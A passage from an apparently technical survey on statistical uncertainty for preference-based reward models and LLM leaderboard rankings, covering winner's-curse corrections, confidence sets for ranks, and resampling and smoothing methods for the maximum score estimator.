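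This is a form of the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows the same decline in coverage for the best of 2, 10 and 50 policies in a trial, with the largest decline when the policies are close. In a linear reward model, the errors aren't independent because every score uses the same estimated weights. Similar responses have similar errors, which makes the problem milder. But a search over very varied responses, as in policy training, may find one that scores well mainly because its features line up with the error in the weights.

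A simultaneous guarantee solves the problem. If every candidate's interval contains its true value, the winner's interval does too, however the developer picked the winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) builds on this argument to give narrower intervals. Its method allocates little of the allowed error to candidates that are too far behind to win, so the winner's interval shrinks towards the ordinary one when there is a clear winner.

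The guarantee still averages over datasets in which different responses win, so its errors could be concentrated in the rare datasets where an unlikely response wins. Andrews and colleagues also construct intervals that have the right coverage given which candidate won, but these can be very long when the top candidates are close. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the expected length of one standard version is infinite. Another option is to choose the winner with half the data and evaluate it with the other half, but this makes the choice less reliable and the evaluation less precise.

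### From pairs to ranks

A response's rank depends on how it compares with every other response. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) constructs a confidence set for a rank by counting how many competitors are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. One of its examples ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do later in life. Trenton's estimate is third. Simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between Trenton and the other four areas show that one area is clearly better and one is clearly worse, but leave two undecided. The confidence set for Trenton's rank therefore runs from 2 to 4.

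The counting works for several kinds of claim, which Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues define separately in *csranks* (2024). A marginal set covers the rank of one item named in advance, and requires intervals only for the differences that involve that item. Simultaneous sets cover every item's rank at once, and require intervals for all pairs. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) proves the joint guarantee for a classical family of such intervals. A third kind of set contains every item that could be among the best τ. In the five-area example, only one area could be the best, but four could be in the top two.

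A developer who wants to pick a single response needs the set for τ = 1. If it contains several responses, the developer can't tell from the data which is best, even if it's clear that most of the others are worse.

### Pointwise and uniform validity

Most of these guarantees hold only in the limit as the sample size n grows, and they can be pointwise or uniform. A method is pointwise valid if, for each fixed population, its coverage approaches at least 95% as n increases. It is uniformly valid if its worst coverage over all the populations under consideration approaches at least 95%.

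The difference matters most for near-ties. Consider a method that simply reports the estimated order of two responses as certain. If the true difference is D and the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1/√n, the reported order is right with these probabilities:

| n | D = 0.1 | D = 0.01 | D = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 54% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

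Every column approaches 100%, so the method is pointwise valid for any nonzero difference. But at every n there are differences for which it is hardly better than a coin flip. Reward models rank so many pairs that some will always have such a difference, so a pointwise guarantee offers little protection.

The standard bootstrap for ranks can be overconfident even when the underlying estimates are well behaved. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, found this when the true values are tied or close. Mogstad and colleagues show that the bootstrap can miss its stated coverage with as few as three items, and they provide an alternative that is uniformly valid.

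A guarantee that holds at every sample size avoids the distinction. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems that control robots, where 20 or 30 trials per system are typical and large-sample approximations are hard to trust. Its method limits the probability of ranking at least one pair wrongly, no matter when the experimenter stops, and leaves pairs unranked if the evidence is too weak.

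### A certain ranking of an unpredictable choice

None of these statements predicts what one person will choose. Suppose 52% of people prefer the first of two responses. With 10,000 independent votes, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a 52% vote share is four standard errors above one half, which is strong evidence that most people prefer the first response. The next person's choice is still almost a coin flip, however many votes are collected.

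The confidence region can also leave a pair undecided even though everyone would agree on its ranking. This can happen when the pair differs in a way the training comparisons never covered, and more comparisons that cover that difference would settle the ranking.

A developer who reads a Bradley–Terry reward model's predicted probability as confidence can confuse a close vote with a lack of information. A prediction of 52% might mean that the model has learned that annotators are closely split on the pair, or that it has learned nothing about the pair. The sign loss doesn't give a probability, so any measure of confidence has to come from a confidence region or something similar.

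### Rankings of language models

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) applies these ideas to public leaderboards, where people vote between answers from two language models. The method fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, with each language model's utility linear in features of the prompt. It then constructs simultaneous intervals for the utility differences. A pair is resolved if its interval excludes zero, and counting the resolved pairs gives a set of possible ranks for each language model.

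One analysis of about 140,000 votes covers ten models and ten prompt categories. Most of its 95% confidence sets for rank are wide. For prompts tagged only as mathematics, ChatGPT-4o has an estimated rank of 3, but its set runs from 1 to 7. For a mixture of tags that represents complex coding, Qwen-Max ranks between 1 and 3 and Grok-4 ranks last. For a creative mixture, Grok-4 ranks first and Qwen-Max ranks between 4 and 10.

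Another analysis uses about 55,000 votes on five older models and lets the ranking vary with prompt length. Between 14 and 88 tokens (word fragments), the simultaneous confidence sets fix the first, second and last places. Beyond 1,127 tokens, they include every rank for every model. For very long prompts, the ranking depends almost entirely on the slope of each model's utility with respect to length, and the votes aren't enough to tell the slopes apart.

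The tables for single categories contain 100 marginal sets, each with a 5% chance of error, so on average up to five could be wrong. Avelar Menendez and colleagues single out Grok-4's result on prompts tagged only for specificity, where its set contains only first place. That is one of two single-rank sets in the tables, and a marginal guarantee doesn't cover a result picked because it stands out. They also split conversations into separate comparisons and treat these as independent. Votes from one conversation probably resemble each other, which would make the intervals too narrow.

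*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It defines a model's score directly from preference probabilities, for example as its average win rate. Any machine-learning method can estimate those probabilities. A correction then removes the bias that errors in these estimates would cause, which allows simultaneous confidence intervals for the scores.

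Like csranks, both leaderboard methods rely on estimators that converge at the usual root-n rate and have normal errors. Avelar Menendez and colleagues, for instance, compute their interval widths by simulating from a normal distribution. The sign estimator has neither property, so using its estimates in the same formulas would give the wrong widths. But the counting step requires only that all the intervals contain their true values at once with the stated probability, so it would work just as well with any valid confidence region for the sign estimator's direction.

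## Keeping the sign loss and changing the resampling

Developers can keep the sign loss and still get a valid confidence region for the sign estimator's direction by changing how they resample. The loss is worth keeping because it requires only that the noise in people's choices have median zero for each pair.

Changing the loss gives up some of this generality. In his interview with Lee, Horowitz says his smoothed version of the estimator needs stronger assumptions than the original. Patra and colleagues add that smoothing biases the estimate, and that the usual corrections work poorly when the spread of the noise varies or its distribution has several peaks. Annotators who disagree can cause both problems. Two camps with different tastes can give the noise two peaks. The peaks are further apart, and the spread is therefore larger, on pairs that differ in the features the camps disagree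 about.

The sign estimator's error also has a well-defined limit distribution. The standard bootstrap fails to reproduce it only because it adds resampling noise to a non-smooth empirical loss, so it makes sense to fix the resampling.

### Smaller resamples

The simplest repair is to refit on far fewer comparisons than the dataset contains.

1. Fit the sign estimator to all n comparisons and call the result θ̂.
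2. Draw m comparisons at random, with m much smaller than n, and refit to get θ*.
3. Multiply the difference θ* − θ̂ by m^(1/3), which puts it on a scale that doesn't depend on the sample size.
4. Repeat many times and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results, q₁ and q₂.
5. Report the interval from θ̂ − q₂/n^(1/3) to θ̂ − q₁/n^(1/3).

Subsampling draws the m comparisons without replacement, while the m-out-of-n bootstrap draws them with replacement. θ can be an angle when there are two features, and with more features the same steps work for any single number computed from the direction, such as the reward difference between two responses.

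Subsampling works because each subsample is a random sample of m comparisons from the population. The error of θ* therefore has exactly the distribution of the estimator's error at sample size m, which, after rescaling, is close to its limit when m is large. The algorithm measures this error from θ̂ instead of from the true direction. This has little effect if m is much smaller than n, because the ratio of θ̂'s typical error to θ*'s is (m/n)^(1/3), which goes to zero if m grows more slowly than n. The data contain about n/m subsamples that don't overlap, so the estimated quantiles become more stable as n/m grows.

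The jaggedness of the loss also matters less when m is smaller than n, the size of the original sample. Estimates from a sample of m comparisons are off by about m^(−1/3). Over that distance, the expected loss rises by about m^(−2/3), while the noise in the original sample's loss is about m^(−1/6)·n^(−1/2), which is √(m/n) times the rise. In the standard bootstrap, m equals n, so the noise is about as large as the rise.

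Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and draws 5,000 at a time. In the earlier example where everyone has the same weights, about 95% of the refitted directions would fall within 10.6° of the truth. The full dataset is 20 times as large, so its error is 20^(1/3) = 2.71 times smaller, and the developer reports a margin of 3.9°. Drawing with replacement would change little, because only about 2.5% of the comparisons in each sample would be repeats.

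### Choosing m and finding the rate

The value of m must be small enough that the bumps and the error in θ̂ don't distort the result, but large enough that the estimator's distribution at size m is close to its limit. The table shows the distortion from too large an m when n = 100,000, ignoring constants.

| m | Height of bumps relative to rise | Error of θ̂ relative to error of θ* |
|---|---|---|
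| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 20,000 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |

Even with m = 5,000, the centre of the resampled distribution is off by more than a third of a typical resampling error. Reducing the offset to a tenth of a typical error would mean cutting m to 100 comparisons per refit, which is enough only for a very simple reward model. Patra and colleagues say that choosing m well is very difficult and that most data-driven rules for doing so require a great deal of computation.

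The developer must also know the convergence rate, because the algorithm uses it to convert errors at size m into errors at size n. If the developer in the example assumed the root-n rate, the algorithm would use a conversion factor of √20 = 4.47 and report a margin of 2.4°. This interval would contain the true direction only about 76% of the time.

The cube-root rate depends on how choice probabilities behave near ties. If they differ from one half only by an amount proportional to the square of the distance from the dividing line, the expected loss grows as δ³ and the rate is n^(−1/5). The interval should then be divided by 20^(1/5) = 1.82, and dividing by 2.71 instead makes it a third too short.

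*Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa, 2023) lists the need to know or estimate the exact convergence rate as a drawback of subsampling. A developer can estimate the rate by comparing the spread of refits at several subsample sizes. If the spread halves when the subsamples grow from 1,000 to 8,000 comparisons, the estimated exponent is 1/3. An error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the interval's length by about 16% when the full dataset is 20 times as large as the subsample.

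The estimated rate can be poor. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* includes simulations with two features, 100 to 1,000 comparisons and subsamples of size n^(2/3). Subsampling with an estimated rate came close to its nominal 90% coverage when choice probabilities moved quickly away from one half near the dividing line, but fell well short when they moved away more slowly.

### New labels from smoothed choice probabilities

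Patra and colleagues avoid choosing m by drawing full-sized samples from a smoothed version of the population. Their smoothed bootstrap has five steps.

1. Estimate the density of the difference vectors X, for instance by placing a small bell curve on each observed vector.
2. Estimate the probability that people choose the first response as a smooth function of X, by averaging the choices on nearby pairs.
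3. Draw n new difference vectors from the estimated density and give each a new label drawn from the estimated probability. If 60% of people choose the first response on pairs like this one, the new label is 1 with probability 0.6.
4. Refit the sign estimator to the new data.
5. Measure the refit's error from the direction that minimises the expected sign loss in the smoothed population.

The expected loss in this artificial population is smooth, as it is in the real one, so refitting reproduces the right kind of error. The artificial and real samples are the same size, so no conversion from m to n is needed. The last step is necessary because the best direction in the artificial population can differ from θ̂, in which case measuring from θ̂ would add a spurious shift. The two can differ because the points where the estimated choice probability equals one half need not form a straight line.

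This resampling requires an accurate estimate of a density in as many dimensions as there are features. The consistency theorem requires the estimate's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/3). If the density has r derivatives and there are d features, the best achievable rate is n^(−r/(2r + d)), which is faster than n^(−1/3) only if r exceeds d. With 4,096 features, the density would need more than 4,096 derivatives, and in practice 100,000 comparisons provide almost no information about a density in so many dimensions.

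Patra and colleagues tested the method in the same simulations as the standard bootstrap, with features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 and noise that varied less as the features moved away from zero. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for two features and normal noise, with the average interval length in brackets.

| Comparisons | Smoothed bootstrap | m = n^(2/3) | m = n^(4/5) |
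|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% (0.67) | 72% (0.89) | 70% (0.87) |
| 500 | 93% (0.41) | 87% (0.56) | 85% (0.51) |
| 1,000 | 95% (0.29) | 95% (0.46) | 89% (0.34) |
| 5,000 | 95% (0.16) | 95% (0.21) | 89% (0.16) |

With 500 or more comparisons, the smoothed bootstrap's coverage is close to 95%, and its intervals are shorter than those from the m-out-of-n bootstrap with m = n^(2/3). With more than four features, its coverage falls, but its advantage over the m-out-of-n bootstrap grows. The next table shows coverage with 10,000 comparisons and 500 datasets.

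| Features | Smoothed bootstrap | m = 100 | m = 465 | m = 1,585 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 89% | 87% | 82% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 81% | 76% |
| 5 | 92% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| 6 | 85% | 74% | 67% | 61% |

With six features, the smoothed bootstrap misses the true value three times as often as it should. Patra and colleagues used a standard rule to choose the amount of smoothing, and a better choice might help. They recommend choosing smoothing that fits the data well. This is easier than choosing m because the developer can check the fit directly.

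### Replacing the jagged mean

Cattaneo and colleagues keep the original data and the full sample size, and change the function that each refit maximises. Write M(θ) for minus the sign loss on the original data and M*(θ) for minus the sign loss on a resample of n comparisons drawn with replacement. The standard bootstrap maximises M*(θ). The new method maximises

M*(θ) − M(θ) − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀV̂(θ − θ̂),

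where V̂ estimates V, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected sign loss at its minimum. To fix the scale, one feature has weight 1 and θ contains the remaining weights.

The difference M* − M contains only resampling noise. If the resample includes comparison i N_i times, the difference equals the average of (N_i − 1)·(2Y_i − 1)·sign(X_i·θ), where the sign is taken of the full weighted sum, including the fixed weight. A comparison drawn twice gets a resampling weight of 1, one drawn once gets 0, and one left out gets −1. These resampling weights average zero, so the original loss and its bumps cancel.

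The quadratic term restores the expected loss's smooth shape near its minimum. In the two-feature example, the expected loss rises like 0.2δ², so V is 0.4. After rescaling, the method maximises the same noise minus the same parabola as in the estimator's limit distribution. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the distribution of refits around θ̂ then approaches the distribution of θ̂ around the truth if V̂ approaches V. The interval needs no conversion between sample sizes.

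They offer two ways to estimate V. The general one measures how the sign loss bends over a small step ε. For weights k and l, with e_k denoting a step in weight k alone, the entry is

V̂_kl = −[M(θ̂ + εe_k + εe_l) − M(θ̂ + εe_k − εe_l) − M(θ̂ − εe_k + εe_l) + M(θ̂ − εe_k − εe_l)]/(4ε²).

This estimate is noisy when the step ε is small. The noise in M over a step is about √(ε/n), and dividing by ε² turns it into 1/√(nε³), which shrinks to zero only if nε³ grows without limit. A large step adds a bias of about ε² because the loss isn't exactly quadratic. The two errors balance when ε is proportional to n^(−1/7).

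The other estimator uses a formula specific to the sign loss. Split X into X₁, the feature with weight 1, and Z, the rest, and let K be a bell-shaped curve with area 1 and slope K′. Then

V̂ = −(2/(nh²)) Σ (2Y − 1)·K′((X₁ + Z·θ̂)/h)·ZZᵀ.

The curvature estimate depends mostly on pairs that θ̂ scores as near-ties, and the bandwidth h determines how near they must be. The best h is again proportional to n^(−1/7). The formula is the second derivative of Horowitz's smoothed criterion, so this version smooths the loss, but only to measure its curvature. The estimate θ̂ still comes from the sign loss, and a poor choice of h changes the interval's length but not the quantity it is meant to cover.

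### How well it works

The 2017 version of the paper tests the method on 2,000 datasets of 1,000 choices each, with one free weight and 2,000 resamples per dataset. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with their average length in brackets. In the last column, the spread of the noise depends on the features.

| Method | Logistic noise | Student's t noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
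| Standard bootstrap | 63.9% (0.48) | 64.5% (0.48) | 64.0% (0.25) |
| m = 32 | 99.8% (1.70) | 99.7% (1.75) | 99.9% (1.90) |
| m = 100 | 97.9% (1.19) | 97.9% (1.22) | 98.5% (0.73) |
| m = 252 | 90.2% (0.82) | 89.4% (0.84) | 90.4% (0.45) |
| New method, near-tie formula | 94.7% (0.51) | 94.9% (0.52) | 94.1% (0.28) |
| New method, small steps | 87.7% (0.41) | 88.4% (0.42) | 93.2% (0.27) |

The near-tie formula gives close to 95% coverage with much shorter intervals than the m-out-of-n bootstrap. Cattaneo and colleagues say the intervals are at most half as long, but the figures for m = 252 show them to be about 62% as long. The m-out-of-n results also show how hard it is to transfer a good choice of m from one problem to another. With 1,000 comparisons and m = 32, coverage was 91% in the simulations by Patra and colleagues and above 99% here. One likely reason is that Patra and colleagues estimate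 a unit vector, whose errors are bounded, while the estimate of a free weight can be arbitrarily far off in a small sample.

The new method also needs tuning, but is less sensitive to it. When Cattaneo and colleagues varied the bandwidth from 0.7 to 1.3 times its best value, coverage ranged from 94.1% to 96.2% with logistic noise and from 90.4% to 96.6% with varying noise. The small-step estimator did worse, with coverage from 86.4% to 94.7% under varying noise. With logistic noise, its best step was 1.4, which is not small compared with the true weight of 1. Cattaneo and colleagues suspect that 1,000 observations are too few for this estimator.

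An error in the curvature estimate V̂ has a limited effect when there is one free weight, because the interval's length is proportional to V̂^(−2/3). Overestimating the curvature by 10% shortens the interval by 6%. Overestimating it by 50% shortens the interval by 24% and lowers coverage to about 86%.

The quadratic shape is an assumption, and it fails in the case above where the expected loss rises like δ³, because the curvature at the minimum is then zero. Cattaneo and colleagues have a version for estimators of monotone functions that adapts to an unknown degree of flatness, but their results don't cover the sign estimator.

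### Later proofs

An interval takes its endpoints from quantiles of the resampled distribution. If the limit distribution function could jump, matching that distribution in the limit would not guarantee the right coverage. Until recently, no proof ruled out such jumps for more than one free weight. Cattaneo, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the argmax of a Gaussian Process*, prove that the limit distribution function of the maximum score estimator has no jumps. This makes the intervals from their method valid for any fixed number of weights, and they say that with minor changes the same reasoning covers subsampling and the smoothed bootstrap.

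All of this assumes independent comparisons, but one annotator usually judges many pairs, and several annotators may judge the same pair. Chiang and Rafi (2026) analyse such data in *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence*, with consumers and products as their example. Suppose 1,000 annotators each judge the same 1,000 pairs. Differences in taste between annotators cause errors that don't average out over one annotator's many answers. These errors are approximately normal and shrink with the square root of the number of annotators or pairs, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, they are about 1/√1,000 = 0.032. The cube-root error from a million independent comparisons is about 0.010, so a developer who treated the comparisons as independent would report intervals that are far too short.

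Chiang and Rafi adapt the method of Cattaneo and colleagues by putting random weights on whole annotators and whole pairs instead of on single comparisons. Given a consistent estimate of the curvature, their method reproduces the normal part of the error and exaggerates the cube-root part by a factor of 2^(1/3) (about 1.26). Intervals symmetric around the estimate are therefore, if anything, too long. The theory assumes that every annotator judges every pair, which is rarely even close to true in preference datasets. It still gives a good reason to resample by annotator when annotators contribute many comparisons each.

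### The cost of refitting

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) shows that a 95% interval needs only 39 refits of the reward model, rather than 2,000. If resampling imitates the estimator's error well, the true error and the 39 resampled errors behave like 40 draws from the same distribution. The true error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 40, so it is the smallest or largest with probability 2/40, or 5%. The interval based on the smallest and largest resampled errors therefore has 95% coverage. For a region containing all directions within some angle of θ̂, 19 refits are enough, because the region misses the true direction only if its angle is the largest of the 20.

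This works for any valid resampling method, but the interval is longer and less stable. For normal errors, it is about 10% longer on average than with unlimited refits, and two developers with the same data could get noticeably different intervals. In simulations of 90% intervals, Paul and Kuchibhotla found that the intervals reached 90% coverage with 19 or more refits.

With subsamples of 5,000 out of 100,000 comparisons, 39 refits process about twice as much data as the original fit. The smoothed bootstrap and the method of Cattaneo and colleagues use full-sized samples, so their 39 refits take about 39 times as much computation as the original fit. The refits can run in parallel, and if the features are fixed, the language model has to compute them only once.

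The harder problem is that each refit must minimise the sign loss almost exactly. For the method of Cattaneo and colleagues, the shortfall from the best value must be much smaller than n^(−2/3). With 100,000 comparisons, the number misranked must exceed the best direction's number by far less than 23. Patra and colleagues needed an average of 33 hours for one smoothed-bootstrap interval with six features, 10,000 comparisons and 500 refits, and 3 hours for an m-out-of-n interval with m = 1,585. Their code was not optimised, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of features. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* treats exact minimisation as infeasible with 10 to 50 features and only 200 comparisons. It uses a smoothed estimator and a penalised logistic regression instead, and subsampling then gives regions so large that they always contain the truth.

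A developer can instead train by gradient descent on a smoother loss and repeat that training on resampled data. The intervals then describe the error of a different estimator, whose target may not be the direction of average utility.

### Thousands of features

With 4,096 features, subsampling is unreliable even with unlimited computation. The earlier bound on the number of regions is exact when the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that no 4,096 of them are linearly dependent. For 5,000 comparisons, the bound is almost equal to 2^5,000, the number of possible patterns of choices. Nearly every subsample therefore has a whole range of directions that rank it perfectly. The direction the algorithm returns depends on how it breaks ties, so the spread of the refits no longer measures sampling error at the full sample size.

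The method of Cattaneo and colleagues needs a curvature matrix for 4,095 free weights. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has about 8.4 million entries to estimate, or 84 for each of 100,000 comparisons. The matrix is easy to store, but estimating it with small steps would take about 34 million evaluations of the sign loss. The near-tie formula takes much less computation, but some of its terms are positive and others negative, so the estimated matrix can have negative curvature in some directions. Moving away from θ̂ in those directions then improves the quadratic term, and the refit ends up at the edge of the allowed range. The proofs don't rule this out, because they hold the number of features fixed while the number of comparisons grows.

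The method therefore suits a reward built from a few scores, such as detail and warmth, better than one that uses all of a language model's features. A developer could compress 4,096 features into a handful, ideally using separate data for the compression, and then compute a region for their weights. That region would cover the direction of average utility only if the compression removed nothing that average utility depends on.

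## Smoothing the sign loss

Most of these difficulties come from the jump in the sign loss, so a developer could replace the jump with a smooth curve. This requires the extra assumption that choice probabilities vary smoothly with the features, which is easy to defend for preference data. If person i chooses the first response with probability σ(X·β_i), the share of people who choose it is an average of logistic curves. Each curve has derivatives of every order, and so does the average if extreme weights are rare enough. The sign loss also allows for choice probabilities with corners and wiggles, which this model rules out, so an estimator that ignores smoothness wastes information.

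### Horowitz's estimator

Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, uses a smooth ramp R(t) that rises from 0 to 1, as the logistic function does. The estimator maximises

(1/n) Σ (2Y − 1)·R(X·θ/h).

The bandwidth h sets the width of the ramp. With R = σ and h = 0.1, a reward model that scores the response the annotator chose 0.5 higher than the other gets a credit of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The credit is 0.62 if the chosen response scores only 0.05 higher, and 0.38 if it scores 0.05 lower. The criterion therefore changes gradually as θ rotates. As n grows, h shrinks and the criterion approaches the sign loss.

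### Bias, noise and the rate

A wide ramp averages over more near-ties, which reduces noise but introduces bias. The slope of the criterion at the true direction, which would ideally be zero, shows how the two balance.

1. Only pairs with utility differences of about h or less affect the slope, and there are about nh of them. Each contributes about 1/h, with a nearly random sign. Averaged over n comparisons, the noise is (1/n)·(1/h)·√(nh) = 1/√(nh). The curvature of the criterion is roughly constant, so the noise in the direction is also of order 1/√(nh).
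2. Let m(z) be the average pull on the direction from pairs with utility difference z. People split evenly on ties, so m(0) = 0. The expected slope is an average of m(z) under a bell-shaped curve of width h. If m is smooth, it equals m₁z + m₂z² plus higher powers. The two sides of the bell cancel the odd powers, which leaves a bias proportional to h².
3. With more smoothness, a suitable ramp also cancels the h² term, and in general the bias can be as small as h^s, where s counts derivatives. The bias and noise balance when h^s = 1/√(nh). This gives h = n^(−1/(2s+1)) and an error of n^(−s/(2s+1)).

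| s | Best h | Error | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/5) | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 4 | n^(−1/9) | n^(−4/9) | 4.8 times | 178 times |

Smoothing gives no gain over the sign loss when s = 1, and Horowitz's theorem requires s to be at least 2. The rate approaches root-n as s grows, and for every s it equals the best possible rate given earlier. Its exponent doesn't depend on the number of features.

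A ramp that cancels the h² term has to rise above 1 before settling there. One that Horowitz used in later simulations rises to 1.05, then falls back to 1. The logistic function never exceeds 1, so its bias is of order h² no matter how smooth the choice probabilities are.

In the earlier example with two equal groups, whose weights average to (1, 0), the best h for a logistic ramp and 100,000 comparisons is about 0.09. With this h, about 95% of estimates fall within 2.9° of the truth, compared with 5.6° for the sign loss.

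### Intervals and the bootstrap

The smoothed estimator's error is approximately normal, so a developer can form the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose one feature has its weight fixed at 1 and another, Z, has a free weight. The standard error is √(D/(nh))/|Q|, where

D = (1/(nh)) Σ Z²·R′(X·θ̂/h)²,

Q = (1/(nh²)) Σ (2Y − 1)·Z²·R″(X·θ̂/h).

D measures the noise in the slope and Q is the curvature of the criterion.

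This interval ignores the bias. When s = 2 and h minimises the mean squared error, the bias is half a standard error however large n is, and a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only 92% of the time. One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. If the bias is proportional to h², twice the estimate at bandwidth h minus the estimate at √2·h cancels it. *Local NLLS Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (Blevins and Khan, 2012) proposes a jackknife correction for a related least-squares estimator that standard software can compute. The other remedy is undersmoothing, or choosing h smaller than the value that minimises the mean squared error, so that the bias becomes negligible relative to the noise.

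The standard bootstrap also works again when the ramp is much wider than the estimator's error. The original sample's noise is then nearly linear over the relevant distances, so the extra terms that made the bootstrap fail for the sign loss cancel.

It can also be more accurate than the normal formula. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) warns that the nominal coverage of normal-theory intervals can be very different from the true coverage at realistic sample sizes. Horowitz (1996), in *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, therefore bootstraps the error divided by its standard error:

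1. Draw n comparisons with replacement and refit the smoothed estimator.
2. Recompute the standard error, and divide the difference between the refit and the original estimate by it.
3. Repeat many times, and find the value that 95% of these ratios stay below in absolute size.
4. Use this value in place of 1.96.

Because each resample has its own standard error, the ratios also reflect the uncertainty in the standard error. The normal formula's coverage error is of order 1/(nh), and Horowitz proves that the bootstrap's is of smaller order. The proof assumes at least ten derivatives and a ramp that cancels all bias terms below h⁸.

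Horowitz's simulations used 250 choices, one free weight, three noise distributions and three bandwidths. Tests based on the normal formula rejected the true weight far too often, so the matching intervals missed it too often. At the 5% and 1% levels, halving the bandwidth more than doubled the rejection rate. With the bootstrap, no rejection rate differed significantly from its nominal level, and the bandwidth made little difference. These simulations used a ramp that doesn't satisfy the theory, because it cancels only the terms below h⁴. Results with a ramp that does satisfy it were more sensitive to the bandwidth.

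### Rectified linear units

*ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators* (Chen, Gao and Wen, 2025) replaces the jump in the sign loss with kinks. Here [t]₊ means max(t, 0), the rectified linear unit (ReLU) used in many neural networks. The estimator has two steps.

1. Estimate q(X), the probability that people choose the first response minus ½, by a flexible regression of Y − ½ on X.
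2. Find the θ of length one that maximises the average over pairs of

[q(X) − [−X·θ]₊]₊ + [−q(X) − [X·θ]₊]₊.

Suppose 70% of people choose the first response, so q = 0.2. Any θ that ranks this response higher scores 0.2 on the pair. A θ that ranks it lower by 0.05 scores 0.15, and one that ranks it lower by 0.2 or more scores 0. The true direction agrees with the majority on every pair, so it always gets the full score.

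The first step replaces each yes-or-no label with an estimated probability, which removes most of the noise that slows the sign estimator. The error can then shrink at Horowitz's rate, n^(−s/(2s+1)), and with undersmoothing it is asymptotically normal. (The theorem states the normal limit at this optimal rate, but undersmoothing makes convergence slightly slower, as their lemma for the first step implies.)

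The method requires a regression on all the features. The theorem gives the optimal rate only if s exceeds the number of features. With s = 2 and three features, it guarantees a rate of only about n^(−0.29), which is slower than the cube-root rate. With 4,096 features, the regression is as impractical as the density estimate that the smoothed bootstrap needs.

The second step fits easily into a neural network. One part of the network outputs q(X), and a special layer computes X·θ and applies the ReLUs. Standard gradient-based software can then train θ. The theory covers training θ after fixing q, provided the estimate of q is accurate enough, but it doesn't yet cover training both together.

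Chen and colleagues tested both versions on three features, with 1,000 simulated datasets of each size. The table shows their results converted to root-mean-square angles from the true direction.

| How q is estimated | 1,000 choices | 5,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 6.2° | 4.9° |
| Neural network | 8.3° | 4.9° |
| Neural network trained jointly with θ | 10.0° | 5.2° |

At the cube-root rate, five times as much data would reduce the error by 42%. The kernel version's error fell by only 21%, while the neural network versions' fell by 41% and 48%. Two sample sizes are too few to establish a rate, but the results don't show a clear advantage over the cube root. The simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the test doesn't include the disagreement that makes cross-entropy biased. Chen and colleagues don't report interval coverage or a comparison with Horowitz's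 estimator.

### The annealed sigmoid

To train a reward model by gradient descent, Aouad and colleagues replace sign(t) with 2σ(λt) − 1. When θ has length one, this is Horowitz's criterion with a logistic ramp and h = 1/λ. They start at λ = 1 and repeatedly multiply it by 1.02 up to a maximum of 15, which takes 137 steps. Starting with a small λ makes the optimisation easier, because a steep ramp can create many local optima.

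The value of λ also changes what the reward model learns. When λ is very small, the ramp is almost a straight line, and the best direction is along the average of (2Y − 1)·X. Minimizing cross-entropy gives the same direction when the difference vectors are normally distributed. As λ grows, the best direction moves towards the one that minimizes the sign loss. Minimizing a convex surrogate loss may not lead to that direction.

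In the two-group example, cross-entropy is off by 13°. The table shows the bias that remains at a fixed λ and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals that are not corrected for this bias. Both are calculated from the large-sample formulas.

| λ | Bias | Coverage, 100,000 comparisons | Coverage, 1,000,000 comparisons | Coverage, 10,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5° | 0% | 0% | 0% |
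| 5 | 2.4° | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.35° | 94% | 89% | 40% |

More data makes coverage worse because the intervals shrink around the wrong direction. This bias is absent in some populations. In the example where everyone has the same weights, the biases from different pairs cancel by symmetry at every λ.

If λ is too large for the dataset, the normal approximation breaks down and the estimator behaves more like the sign estimator. This happens with λ = 15 and 10,000 comparisons, because the sampling noise in the estimated curvature is about as large as the curvature itself. Which theory applies therefore depends on how the final λ grows with n.

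| Growth of the final λ | Behaviour of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Normal errors at the root-n rate, around a direction that is usually biased |
| Faster than n^(1/5), slower than n^(1/4) | Normal errors with negligible bias |
| Faster than n^(1/3) | Cube-root rate, and the standard bootstrap fails |

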